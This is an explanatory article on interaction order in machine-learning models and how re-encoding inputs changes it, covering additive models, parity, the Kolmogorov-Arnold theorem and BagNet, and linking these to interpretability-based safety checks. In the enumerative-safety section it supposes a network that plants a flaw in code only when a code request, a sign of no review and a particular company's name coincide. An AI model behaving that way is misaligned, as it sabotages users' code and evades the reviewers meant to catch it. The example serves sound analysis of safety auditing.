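# How the order of feature interactions depends on the input representation

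## What is interaction order, and why would a safety argument count it?

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of values, such as the columns of a patient's record or the pixels of an image, and returns an output, such as a predicted price or a score for each possible label. In some models, each input contributes separately and the contributions add up. In most, what one input contributes depends on the values of others, which statisticians call an interaction. A model's interaction order is roughly the size of the largest group of inputs whose joint effect cannot be broken down into the effects of smaller groups. The idea is about a century old in statistics and has more recently come to matter in AI safety. Some researchers hope to show that a neural network is safe by listing its parts and checking them, but the list is much less useful if the parts do something together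 that none of them does alone.

### Terms, interactions and order

Suppose that drug A alone lowers a patient's blood pressure by 10 points and that drug B alone lowers it by 5. If the effects merely added up, the two drugs together would lower it by 15. Suppose that they in fact lower it by 22. The surplus of 7 belongs to neither drug, and it is the interaction between them. Write a = 1 if the patient takes A and a = 0 if not, and likewise b for B. Then

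drop in pressure = 10a + 5b + 7ab

and the last term counts only when the patient takes both. No sum of one function of a and another function of b can reproduce these numbers. In any such sum A would be worth the same with B as without it, and here A is worth 10 points without B and 17 with it.

A third drug, C, lowers the pressure by 4 on its own and by a further 4 when added to either A or B alone. From the tests of single drugs and pairs, the doctor would predict a drop of 10 + 5 + 4 + 7 = 26 for all three together. If the measured drop is 20 instead, there is a further term of −6 that involves all three drugs and could not have been found by testing them singly or in pairs.

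The general definition follows the same pattern. Let f be a function of n units, x₁ to xₙ, where a unit is whatever one has decided to treat as a single variable. One can always write

f(x) = c + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

with a constant, then a sum over single units, a sum over pairs, a sum over triples and so on, up to a term that depends on all n units at once. That such an expansion exists is trivial, since the last term could be f itself. The interesting question is how early it can stop. The interaction order of f is the smallest k such that f is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k units. The function for drugs A and B has order two, and the one for all three drugs has order three.

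The individual terms are not unique, because one can move a constant, or a part of a pair term that depends on only one unit, from one term to another. Researchers therefore fix a convention, such as requiring every single-unit term to average zero over the data. The order does not depend on that convention, but it does depend on the scale of the output, so one has to specify which output one means. For example, a model that adds up contributions to the log-odds of a patient's death is first-order in log-odds, but it has interactions on the probability scale, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear.

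When units are either on or off, the term for a pair is the output with both units on, minus the two outputs with only one on, plus the output with neither on, which here gives 22 − 10 − 5 + 0 = 7. The term for a larger group is a similar alternating sum over all subsets of the group. So if f has order k, its outputs on inputs with at most k units on determine its outputs on every other input. Most of the appeal of low order comes from this property.

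How strong it is depends on how many terms there are. The number of groups of exactly j units out of n is C(n, j) = n!/(j!(n − j)!), so a function of order k has at most C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k) terms besides the constant. For n = 1,000 the numbers are these:

| Order k | Groups of exactly k units | Terms up to order k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 500,500 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 166,667,500 |

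At one minute per term, a reviewer would need about 17 hours for the first row and about 317 years for the last. With no limit on the order, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible terms, far too many to review.

Order one also makes worst-case guarantees easier to prove, an advantage that the count does not reflect. If a function is a sum of single-unit terms, and the units can vary freely, its highest possible output is the sum of the highest values of the terms. Someone who wants to prove that the output never passes some limit can therefore look for the worst value of each unit separately. With pair terms, the worst value of one unit depends on the others, and finding the worst combination is in general NP-hard. A worst-case guarantee may therefore be hard to get for a function of order two, even though the function is still short to write down.

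### Additive models and their accuracy cost

A model of order one is an additive model. *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions* (Enouen and Liu) traces the history of the idea to Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance in 1925, which drew on decades of crop data from the Rothamsted experimental station in England. In 1949 John Tukey identified non-additivity as the defining property of an interaction. Because experiments were expensive, statisticians often ignored interactions among three or more variables, or assumed they were zero, which reduced the number of runs they needed and didn't require them to believe that the interactions were really absent.

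The modern form is the generalised additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed between 1984 and 1990. It replaces the straight lines of linear regression with a freely shaped curve for each input and adds up the curves. Some researchers built such models without intending to. A popular method of the late 1990s combined many one-question decision trees, and Enouen and Liu point out that their sum was additive because each tree used a single input. In 2013, Yin Lou and colleagues added terms for selected pairs of inputs. This gives a model of order two that people can still inspect, because they can draw each pair term as a coloured map. With enough higher-order terms, the model can represent any function, but it loses the readability that was the reason for using it.

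Limiting a model to a given interaction order, in a given choice of units, can reduce its accuracy. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, trained a separate small neural network on each input column, added up the outputs, and compared this order-one model with models free to use any interaction. In predicting death from the records of intensive-care patients, the additive model scored 0.830 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An unrestricted neural network scored 0.832 and an unrestricted ensemble of decision trees 0.844. The scores varied by 0.006 to 0.009 between different splits of the data, so the additive model's loss of accuracy is indistinguishable from zero relative to the network and small but probably real relative to the trees. On Californian house prices, the additive model had an error of 0.562 against 0.492 for the network, which is about 14% worse.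 The accuracy lost by using an additive model therefore depends on the task and on the unrestricted model chosen for comparison.

In exchange, the person using the model can see all of it as a set of curves. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the curves describe exactly how the model computes its prediction, whereas most explanations of neural networks only approximate it. They went through the curves of the intensive-care model with a doctor. Someone worried about the safety of a much larger network would understandably want a similar description of it.

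### Enumerative safety

Interpretability researchers try to break down a large neural network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way from input to output, into features. A feature is, roughly, one recognisable property that the network represents, such as the presence of Arabic text or of insecure code. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons, which researchers call superposition, so one neuron need not correspond to one feature. The usual tool for separating features is the sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

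*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses the term "enumerative safety" for the hope of explaining everything a model computes in terms of a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. The paper credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues (2022) and calls it "an ambitious dream".

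The reasoning behind it is clearest in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note by Olah (2023). For safety, we want to be able to claim that a model will never lie or never manipulate its users. Ordinary testing cannot support such a claim, because it measures average behaviour over some distribution of inputs, and the worst case may occur on inputs unlike any in the tests. Nobody can run a model on every possible input, but its features are finite in number. Olah suggests that a complete set of them might provide "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to say something about all of the model's behaviour at once. Olah describes the idea as vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working.

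Researchers have since disagreed about this ambition. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why an interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete understanding and turned to work that researchers can test on current models against concrete safety goals. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim and points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful accounts of what networks compute.

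Even with a complete list of a model's features, we couldn't establish that the model is safe by checking that none of them stands for deception. A network that models the world has to represent deception somehow, for example to understand a crime novel. Elhage and colleagues recognized this and wanted to be able to say instead that none of the features connected with deception takes part in certain circuits, where a circuit is a group of features together with the weights that join them. Their proposal was therefore about combinations of features from the start, although the phrase "a complete list of features" tends to hide this.

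*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* compares features with atoms, because the danger of each one is a poor guide to the danger of what can be built from them. A network with a channel that responds to pictures of guns may be dangerous, or it may only be able to recognise guns. The essay adds that a system can deceive even though no single part of it is dangerous. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that a list of features, however long, does not explain how the network uses them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for deception, power-seeking and unsafe code in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, but warns that their existence alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. A satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits these features belong to.

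A network might plant a flaw in a program only when three features are active together: a request for code, a sign that nobody will review it, and the name of one particular company. A reviewer who switched on these features one at a time or in pairs would find nothing wrong, because the harmful effect is a single term of order three. A check on all groups of up to k features can show that the whole network is safe only if the network's order in those features is no more than k, or if there is some other reason to think that the larger terms are harmless.

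We cannot assume that the order is one. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) found that in all 18 settings they tried, adding pair terms improved their predictions of how combinations of features rank. The dictionaries are also large. One that Anthropic trained has 34 million entries, which makes about 578 trillion pairs.

This is why a small loss of accuracy, as in the table above, looks encouraging. If a model limited to single terms and pairs does nearly as well as an unrestricted one, perhaps one could use the limited model and check it term by term. One might also infer, more boldly, that the unrestricted model hardly relied on larger groups of features, so that checking small groups would cover most of what it does.

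Both also assume that everyone knows which input features the terms are functions of. Agarwal and colleagues remark in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if the features they are trained on are interpretable. Hospital records easily meet this condition, because a doctor can understand columns like age and bilirubin level. Even in tables, however, the choice of columns affects what counts as an interaction. Part of the accuracy loss on the Californian house prices probably arises because latitude and longitude are separate columns, which makes "near San Francisco" a joint effect of two units. If the table had one column for the neighbourhood instead, the same effect would be a single-unit term.

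Images and text offer a much wider choice of representations, or ways of describing the same input as a list of variables. The raw inputs, meaning the finest values a model receives, are pixel intensities or characters. Other representations use patches, words, concepts, or the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Enouen and Liu include among additive models an image classifier that sums scores from small patches, some of them 30 by 30 pixels. Its unit order, counted in patches, is one. Its raw order, counted in pixels, may be as high as 900, since nothing limits how pixels interact within a patch. Whether the classifier is "low-order" therefore depends on which units are counted.

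## Can the same function be low-order in one representation and high-order in another?

Yes, replacing two inputs with their sum and difference can turn a pair interaction into an additive function. Rewriting the formula in the same variables does not change its order, because a function has only one order for a given list of variables. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (2026) proves this uniqueness for the rules that update the states of nodes in a network, using the same kind of alternating sum that isolated the interaction between drugs A and B.

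To keep track of a change of variables, write the model as

f(x) = g(e(x))

where x is the list of raw inputs, the encoder e turns x into a list of units z, and g computes the output from z. The raw order of the model is the order of f in x, and its unit order is the order of g in z. These are the orders of two different functions, and they need not agree.

### Sums, differences and rotations

The product x₁x₂ has order two. Its alternating sum over the values 0 and 1 is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for any additive function that sum is zero. But

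x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

so if the encoder outputs the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂, then g(s, d) = s²/4 − d²/4, which is additive. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5 this gives 16 − 1 = 15, as it should. The same encoder can also make things worse. The function x₁² − x₂² is additive in the raw inputs, and in the new units it is the product s·d.

The polynomial degree of x₁x₂ is two in both representations. Substituting weighted sums for variables cannot raise a polynomial's degree, and it cannot lower the degree here either, because the substitution can be reversed. Degree is the number of factors a term multiplies together, counting repeats, while order is the number of different variables in the term. A polynomial's order is at most its degree but can be much lower. For example, x₁⁵ has degree five and order one. The function sin x₁ also has order one, but it has no finite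 degree.

*Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan) expands a function by interaction order, then treats "order of interactions" and degree as the same thing. The difference matters for the paper's own model, which is a sum of powers of weighted sums of the inputs, such as (2x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³. That term has order three in the original inputs, but order one if the weighted sum is treated as a single input, even though its degree is still three. The whole model is therefore additive in the weighted sums, which are learned in training.

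The sum and difference of two variables are, up to scale, the original axes rotated by 45 degrees. Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, search for rotations that remove interactions between a function's variables. If the mixed second derivative of f in xᵢ and xⱼ is zero everywhere, f has an expansion in which no term contains both variables. Given the function's derivatives at many points, their method therefore looks for a single rotation that makes as many mixed derivatives as possible vanish. One of their examples adds a sine wave along each of two axes rotated by 45 degrees. The function is additive in the rotated axes, but its slope along the original x₁ axis varies with x₂, so it cannot equal a sum of one-variable functions of x₁ and x₂. *Optimally rotated coordinate systems for adaptive least-squares regression on sparse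 grids* (2018) rotates the data for a similar reason before fitting a regression. One could in principle also rotate the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

Some rotation makes any quadratic function additive, but this is no longer true for x₁x₂x₃. A rotation that made it additive would have to diagonalise its matrix of second derivatives at every point, and matrices that one rotation diagonalises must commute. The matrices at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) do not. If we allow four units for the three inputs, however, the product becomes additive after all:

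24x₁x₂x₃ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ + (x₁ − x₂ − x₃)³ + (−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ + (−x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³

### Parity

The effect is clearer with bits. The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its alternating sum is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which is nonzero, so it has order two. Now let the encoder output y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, since x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. In the new representation, the XOR of x₁ and x₂ has order one because it is just y₁, but x₁ has gone from order one to order two.

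Cryptographers and coding theorists often call XOR linear because it is addition in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The parity of m bits has degree one as a polynomial modulo 2, but degree m as a polynomial with real coefficients (O'Donnell, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*). Interaction order concerns sums of real numbers, so the relevant degree is m. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, then x² = 1, so squares disappear and interaction order equals polynomial degree.

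In that notation, the parity of a group of bits is their product: +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Take 16 independent fair bits in four blocks of four and let the score be the sum of the block parities:

f = x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀x₁₁x₁₂ + x₁₃x₁₄x₁₅x₁₆

With the blocks as units, this is an additive model with four terms. In bits, it has order four, and no bit-level model of order three can explain any of its variance. To see why, take any function t of at most three bits. It misses at least one bit of every block. The missing bit is a fair coin, independent of everything t depends on, so whatever the value of t, the parity of that block is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Hence t is uncorrelated with every block parity and therefore with the score. The same holds for any sum h of such functions, so the mean squared error of h as a prediction of f is

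E[(f − h)²] = E[f²] + E[h²] = 4 + E[h²]

which is smallest when h = 0. There are 696 groups of one, two or three bits, and someone who checked all of them would find no effect anywhere.

Functions of the same order can differ greatly in this respect. O'Donnell shows that the products of subsets of the bits are uncorrelated with each other, so a function's variance is the sum of the squares of their coefficients. The majority vote of three bits is

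½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

and has order three. Its single-bit terms carry 3 × (½)² = ¾ of the variance, and the triple carries the remaining quarter. (The lecture notes print one half for each, apparently a slip.) An additive model would therefore do fairly well on majority and fail completely on parity, though both have order three when there are three bits.

How much of the variance an additive model captures also depends on how the inputs are distributed. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) builds a test function from products of inputs that vary evenly between −1 and 1, because with positive inputs a linear model could predict part of each product. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best additive model explains 6/7 of the variance of x₁x₂. If they are uniform between −1 and 1, it explains none, although the order is still two.

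### Grouping inputs into blocks

When the units are groups of raw inputs, as with patches of pixels, the two orders constrain each other. Suppose that the units are disjoint groups that together cover all the raw inputs, with at most b inputs in each. Then

unit order ≤ raw order ≤ b × unit order

For the left-hand inequality, we can write f as a sum of terms that each depend on at most r raw inputs. Those inputs lie in at most r groups, so each term depends on at most r units. For the right-hand inequality, we can write f as a sum of terms that each depend on at most k units. These units contain at most kb raw inputs, so each term depends on at most kb raw inputs. The right-hand argument also holds when the groups overlap, so it covers BagNet, an image classifier that adds up scores from overlapping patches.

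So grouping can never raise the order, and it can lower it by a factor of at most b. The four-block score reaches this limit, with a raw order of four, a unit order of one and b = 4. How much grouping helps depends on where the boundaries fall:

| Units for the four-block score | Number of units | Unit order | Possible terms up to that order | Entries in a full table for one term of that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
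| Single bits | 16 | 4 | 2,516 | 16 |
| Neighbouring pairs | 8 | 2 | 36 | 16 |
| The four blocks | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Four groups with one bit from each block | 4 | 4 | 15 | 65,536 |
| All 16 bits as one unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 65,536 |

The third and fourth rows use groups of the same size, but the order is one in the third and four in the fourth because every parity in the fourth row includes inputs from all the groups. The last row trivially has order one because its single unit has no others to interact with, and the one term is a table of the whole function.

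### What an unrestricted encoder can do

If there are no limits on the encoder, the claim that a model is additive in some representation is trivial, because it is true of every model. Let the encoder output the single unit z = f(x), and let g(z) = z. Then g has order one whatever f is, because the encoder has already computed any interactions in f.

An encoder can lower the order of f even if it is fixed before anyone has seen f. For example, it can pack two numbers into one by interleaving their decimal digits, so that 0.27 and 0.58 become 0.2578. This loses no information, and every function of the two inputs becomes a function of one unit. Skopenkov (2010), in *Basic embeddings and Hilbert's 13th problem*, makes a similar remark about one-to-one correspondences between a line segment and a square, and concludes that Hilbert's problem is interesting only for continuous functions. Interleaving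 is not continuous, since 0.4999 and 0.5000 are close together but give very different codes.

Even continuity is not enough, as a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold from 1957 shows. David Hilbert had conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables could not be built from continuous functions of two, and the theorem refutes this in a strong form. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, state it for any continuous function f of d inputs between 0 and 1. There are continuous functions of one variable, φ and ψ, such that

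f(x) = Σ ψq(φq1(x₁) + φq2(x₂) + … + φqd(xd))

where the sum runs over q = 1, …, 2d + 1. The inner functions φ do not depend on f. Only the outer functions ψ do.

We can read the inner sums as an encoder with 2d + 1 units, each additive in the raw inputs, and the right-hand side as an additive model in those units. One continuous encoder, chosen in advance, therefore makes every continuous function additive. For 1,000 inputs, it needs only 2,001 units. This is a much stronger result than the trivial z = f(x), which needs a new encoder for every f.

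The number of units is the smallest possible. *A simpler proof of Sternfeld's Theorem* (2021) discusses the result that, if d is greater than one, then for every continuous encoder with only 2d units, some continuous function is not additive in those units.

According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), the encoder's inner functions cannot be continuously differentiable if they are to work for every f, but they can be Lipschitz, which means that their slopes stay bounded. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (2020) studies a variant that sends each input to a point of a Cantor set, a fractal set of points on a line, from which the outer function reconstructs the value of f. This is close to digit interleaving followed by a lookup table, so inspecting the units or the curves drawn over them would reveal little.

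Requiring a smooth encoder offers less protection than it seems to. It means that not every function can be represented exactly, but the fractal shapes arise because the theorem requires an exact identity. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) builds approximate versions whose inner and outer functions are both twice differentiable, and trained models are approximations anyway.

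An additive claim does have content when the encoder is simple enough to state. Mukherjee and Talukdar discuss the function

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

which has order four in its raw inputs. With the two units a = x₁² + x₂² and b = x₃² + x₄² it has order two, and its logarithm is additive. Anyone can check what a and b are, so the lower order tells us something about the function.

### Why no re-encoding of n bits helps every function

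An invertible encoder that outputs as many bits as it receives can lower the order of a chosen function, such as XOR, but only by raising the order of another.

The proof is by counting dimensions. A function on n bits is a list of 2ⁿ outputs, so these functions form a space of dimension 2ⁿ. The functions of order at most k form a subspace with the products of at most k bits as a basis, so its dimension is 1 + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k). For n = 16 and k = 3, that is 697 out of 65,536. The functions of order at most k in the new bits form a subspace of the same dimension, because the dimension depends only on n and k.

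Suppose the re-encoding raises no function's order. Then every function of order at most k in the old bits also has order at most k in the new ones, so the old subspace lies inside the new one. The two subspaces have the same dimension, so they are equal. This holds for every k, so every function keeps its order. A re-encoding that lowers one function's order must therefore raise another's, just as the XOR encoder swapped the orders of x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂.

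Most functions of n bits have order n in every invertible n-bit representation. A function has order below n only if its outputs on inputs with an even number of ones have the same total as its outputs on the rest. Re-encoding changes which half of the inputs counts as even, so a function has order n in every such representation if its outputs can't be split into two groups of equal size with the same total. The two drugs are an example. Blood pressure dropped by 0 with neither drug, 10 with A, 5 with B and 22 with both. These add up to 37, which is odd, so no two of them can have the same total as the other two, and no relabelling of the four treatments with two bits will make the effects additive.

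A third bit changes this. Let c = a XOR b, so that c = 1 if the patient takes exactly one of the drugs. Then ab = (a + b − c)/2, and

drop in pressure = 10a + 5b + 7ab = 13.5a + 8.5b − 3.5c

which is additive in a, b and c. The trick works because the three bits are not free to vary. Only four of their eight combinations ever occur.

### Order on the data and order on all inputs

When some combinations of units never occur, a model's order on the data can be lower than its order on all inputs. The order on the data is the smallest order of any function that agrees with the model on the combinations that do occur. The order on all inputs is the order of the model's own formula, evaluated on every combination.

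In the simplest case, x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Then x₁x₂ and x₁² agree on every example, although x₁x₂ has order two and x₁² has order one. More data of this kind would not distinguish them, but they differ on a new input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −3, where x₁x₂ is −9 and x₁² is 9. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) makes the same point with an example one order higher, where setting x₃ = x₁ makes the three-way product x₁x₂x₃ equal to the two-way function x₁²x₂.

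Such gaps can arise without an exact copy. If a hospital prescribes drug B only to patients who already take A, its records might contain drops of 0, 10 and 22. An additive model fits these perfectly, with 10 points for A and 12 for B. But for a patient who took B alone, the model would predict a drop of 12, when the true drop is 5.

Skopenkov gives an exact criterion for two variables, in the form of a game on a chessboard. One player writes any numbers in the marked squares. The other tries to choose a weight for every row and column so that each number is the sum of its row and column weights. The second player can always win if and only if no rook can make a closed tour that starts and turns only on marked squares. The smallest closed tour uses the four corners of a rectangle, where the alternating sum of the numbers must be zero for the second player to win. If the marked squares are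 the combinations of values that occur in the data, an interaction can be detected only if they allow a closed tour. The hospital has only three of the four corners, so any numbers would have looked additive.

In the literature on Kolmogorov's theorem, a set is called basic if every continuous function on it is additive. One of Skopenkov's exercises is to show that the four points (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) form a basic set, and these are the only values that (a, b, c) can take. The Kolmogorov–Arnold encoder likewise maps the d-dimensional set of inputs to a basic set in a space of 2d + 1 dimensions. Most combinations of values of the 2d + 1 units lie outside this set, where f does not constrain the additive model.

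Some conditions remove the ambiguity. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan et al., 2019) defines a pure interaction as the variance that no smaller set of features can represent, and stresses that one must specify the data distribution before interpreting any term. For independent inputs, this definition splits a function into uncorrelated terms. For dependent inputs, *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet et al., 2023) proves that a unique decomposition exists under two assumptions. The first limits the statistical dependence between groups of inputs, and the second rules out perfect functional dependence, such as x₂ = x₁. For continuous inputs, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet et al., 2026) assumes that the probability density stays above some positive minimum throughout a box. Every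 combination of values in the box can then occur, so a continuous model has the same order on the data as on the box.

In practice, inputs are often correlated without being copies of each other, so the order is well defined in principle but hard to estimate. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* warns that strong correlation makes different orders hard to tell apart long before the dependence is perfect. It adds that if a model must use one order, the choice is arbitrary and changes when someone retrains the model from another random start.

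Conversely, an additive effect can look like an interaction. In an example from a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, the outcome is y = x² plus noise, and a second variable z has no effect but has a correlation of 0.5 with x. A standard regression on x, z and xz has no x² term, so the xz term captures part of its effect. If x and z are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the coefficient of xz approaches 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, although the true interaction is zero. *Interacting With Curves*, a paper by the same author, reports that such regressions can find a false interaction every time in realistic situations. The post recommends generalised additive models instead, which recover the true pattern in this example.

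## What do models that add up image patches or words show?

Before deep learning, the most successful large-scale image classifiers borrowed a method from text. A bag-of-words model counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in a document and ignores word order. Image researchers did the same with "visual words", which are clusters of similar-looking image fragments. A linear classifier that uses these counts adds a fixed amount of evidence for each fragment, whatever else is in the picture. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports that such models reached at most 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, meaning that the correct label was among the model's five best guesses for at most 75% of images. Brendel and Bethge's own model also adds up evidence from image fragments,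 but it computes that evidence with a deep network instead of counting visual words.

### BagNet

Their model, BagNet, is a variant of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. It computes 2,048 numbers from each square patch of q × q pixels, and a linear classifier turns these into one score s per class. The score of the whole image is the average over its N overlapping patches:

score(image) = (s(patch₁) + s(patch₂) + … + s(patch_N))/N

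As with log-odds, the sum holds for these scores and not for the probabilities that a last step computes from them.

ResNet-50 also averages over the positions of its last layer and then applies a linear classifier. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) point out in *PatchGuard* that one can swap these two steps and get an average of local scores. An ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore additive in its own final features, but each local score can depend on a region of 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole 224 × 224 image. Brendel and Bethge used single-position filters in place of most of the filters that combine neighbouring positions. This limits each local score to a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and it is the only important difference from ResNet-50.

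BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The lower figure is about the level of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. On the stricter top-1 measure, which counts only the model's best guess, Xiang and colleagues report 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 56.5% for BagNet with 17-pixel patches, a difference of almost 20 percentage points.

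A 33-pixel patch contains 33² = 1,089 pixels with three colour values each, so by the bound for grouped inputs, BagNet's raw order is at most 3 × 33² = 3,267. The limit is 867 for 17-pixel patches and 243 for 9-pixel patches. The whole image has 150,528 colour values, so these limits exclude the largest groups, but they help little with reviewing the model term by term. A single 33-pixel patch has about 5.3 million pairs of colour values and 5.8 billion triples. The function s is a deep network and can use any of them, along with any larger group in the patch.

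BagNet has the form of a generalised additive model, Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), in which each xᵢ is an image patch. It can recognise an eye or a beak because its units are patches. The model would be far weaker if each xᵢ were a single pixel. Whether two neighbouring pixels differ, which is the simplest kind of edge, is the XOR of two inputs and has order two, so a sum of single-pixel functions cannot detect edges. If that sum also used the same function at every position, as BagNet does, it could respond only to how much of each colour the image contains. The formula is the same for pixels and patches, so the two are easy to confuse.

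Patch size also limits how far apart interacting pixels can be, which is different from limiting the order of their interactions. No BagNet can compute a function that compares pixels in opposite corners of the image two at a time, which has order two in pixels, but a BagNet could in principle compute the parity of a thousand neighbouring pixels, which has order one thousand. The accuracies above therefore measure how much it helps to let more distant pixels interact. When the patches grew from 17 to 33 pixels, top-5 accuracy rose by 7.1 points, and unless the larger version is simply easier to train, the gain comes from groups of pixels too spread out for a 17-pixel patch. The accuracies don't measure how many pixels have to interact within a patch.

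Additivity in patches makes some mistakes easy to explain. Brendel and Bethge searched the validation images for the patches that scored highest for each class. Many of the patches for the tench, a large fish, showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. When BagNet mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, the patches with the most weight were green edges of sliced cucumber. This kind of diagnosis doesn't require knowing how the network computes s. But the search covers only patches that occur in the validation set, and some other patch may score far higher.

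### Masking parts of an image one at a time and together

Ordinary networks have no limit on patch size, but they might still behave almost additively. To test this, Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid of squares and masked every second square in every second row by filling it with its average colour. This masks about a quarter of the image and leaves a gap as wide as one square between neighbouring masks. They then measured how far the score of a class dropped, first with all the masks in place and then with each mask on its own. If distant parts of the image do not interact, then

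drop with all masks = sum of the drops with single masks

For BagNet, this holds exactly when the masks are more than q pixels apart, because then no patch touches two of them. An additive model would give five loose wheels a higher bicycle score than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because each wheel adds the same amount to the score whether or not there is a frame.

Brendel and Bethge calculated the correlation between the two sides of the equation for the ordinary networks, using squares of several sizes. VGG-16, an older 16-layer network, showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more of these interactions.

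This is decent evidence that long-range interactions matter little to VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs, but a correlation can miss large interactions because it does not change when one side is multiplied by a positive constant. If the summed drops for three images were 2, 4 and 6 and the joint drops were 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though each joint drop is only half the summed drop. Mask size and the gap between masks also increase together in this design, so the test cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of masking larger pieces. Two masks less than a patch apart can interact even in BagNet, so the test provides no evidence about short-range interactions, which are probably the majority.

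Some of the paper's other comparisons support the same conclusion. VGG-16's scores correlate with BagNet's at 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserves local texture but destroys the overall shape, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images very hard to recognise.

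Scrambling, unlike masking, tests whether a network's output depends on where things are in the image. A model that added up a separate function for each position, so that sky counted only at the top of the image, would be perfectly additive but would still fail on scrambled images. Scrambling also wouldn't affect a network that counted wheels and frames anywhere in the image and multiplied the two counts, even though that network would have strong interactions. VGG-16 looks close to BagNet on both tests, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

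In a further experiment, the researchers masked the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that contributed most to BagNet's decision, about 13% of the image, and measured the effect on other networks. Masking the squares chosen by the 17-pixel BagNet lowered the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 in VGG-16 but only to 0.37 in ResNet-152, a much deeper network. The best of four standard methods with full access to VGG-16 was slightly less effective on that network, lowering the probability to 0.16.

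Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks improved on the old bag-of-features models mostly through better fine-tuning, and less through a different decision strategy. This seems fair for VGG-16. The deeper networks are more accurate, have stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, and depend less on individual patches, so part of their advantage may well come from interactions that BagNet cannot have. The paper doesn't establish this, since the networks differ in many other ways.

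### The accuracy cost on other images

Later researchers trained BagNet-type models on other images, many of them medical, where a doctor may want to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Paschali, Naeem and colleagues (*Deep Learning Under the Microscope*) classified microscope images of tissue as malignant or benign. Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (*This actually looks like that*) looked for drusen, small deposits under the retina. Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, 2025) graded two eye diseases from photographs of the retina. The table lists their results alongside those of Xiang and colleagues. All the patch models average their patch scores, and all figures are top-1 accuracies.

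| Task | Patch width in pixels | Patch model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 17 | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| ImageNette, 10 of the ImageNet classes | 17 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes, enlarged images | 17 | 85.4% | 97.0% |
| Age-related macular degeneration, six grades | 33 | 74.5% | 78.2% |
| Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | 33 | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| Drusen, present or absent | 33 | 98.8% | 99.4% |
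| Colon tissue, malignant or benign | 9 | 98.0% | 93.0% |
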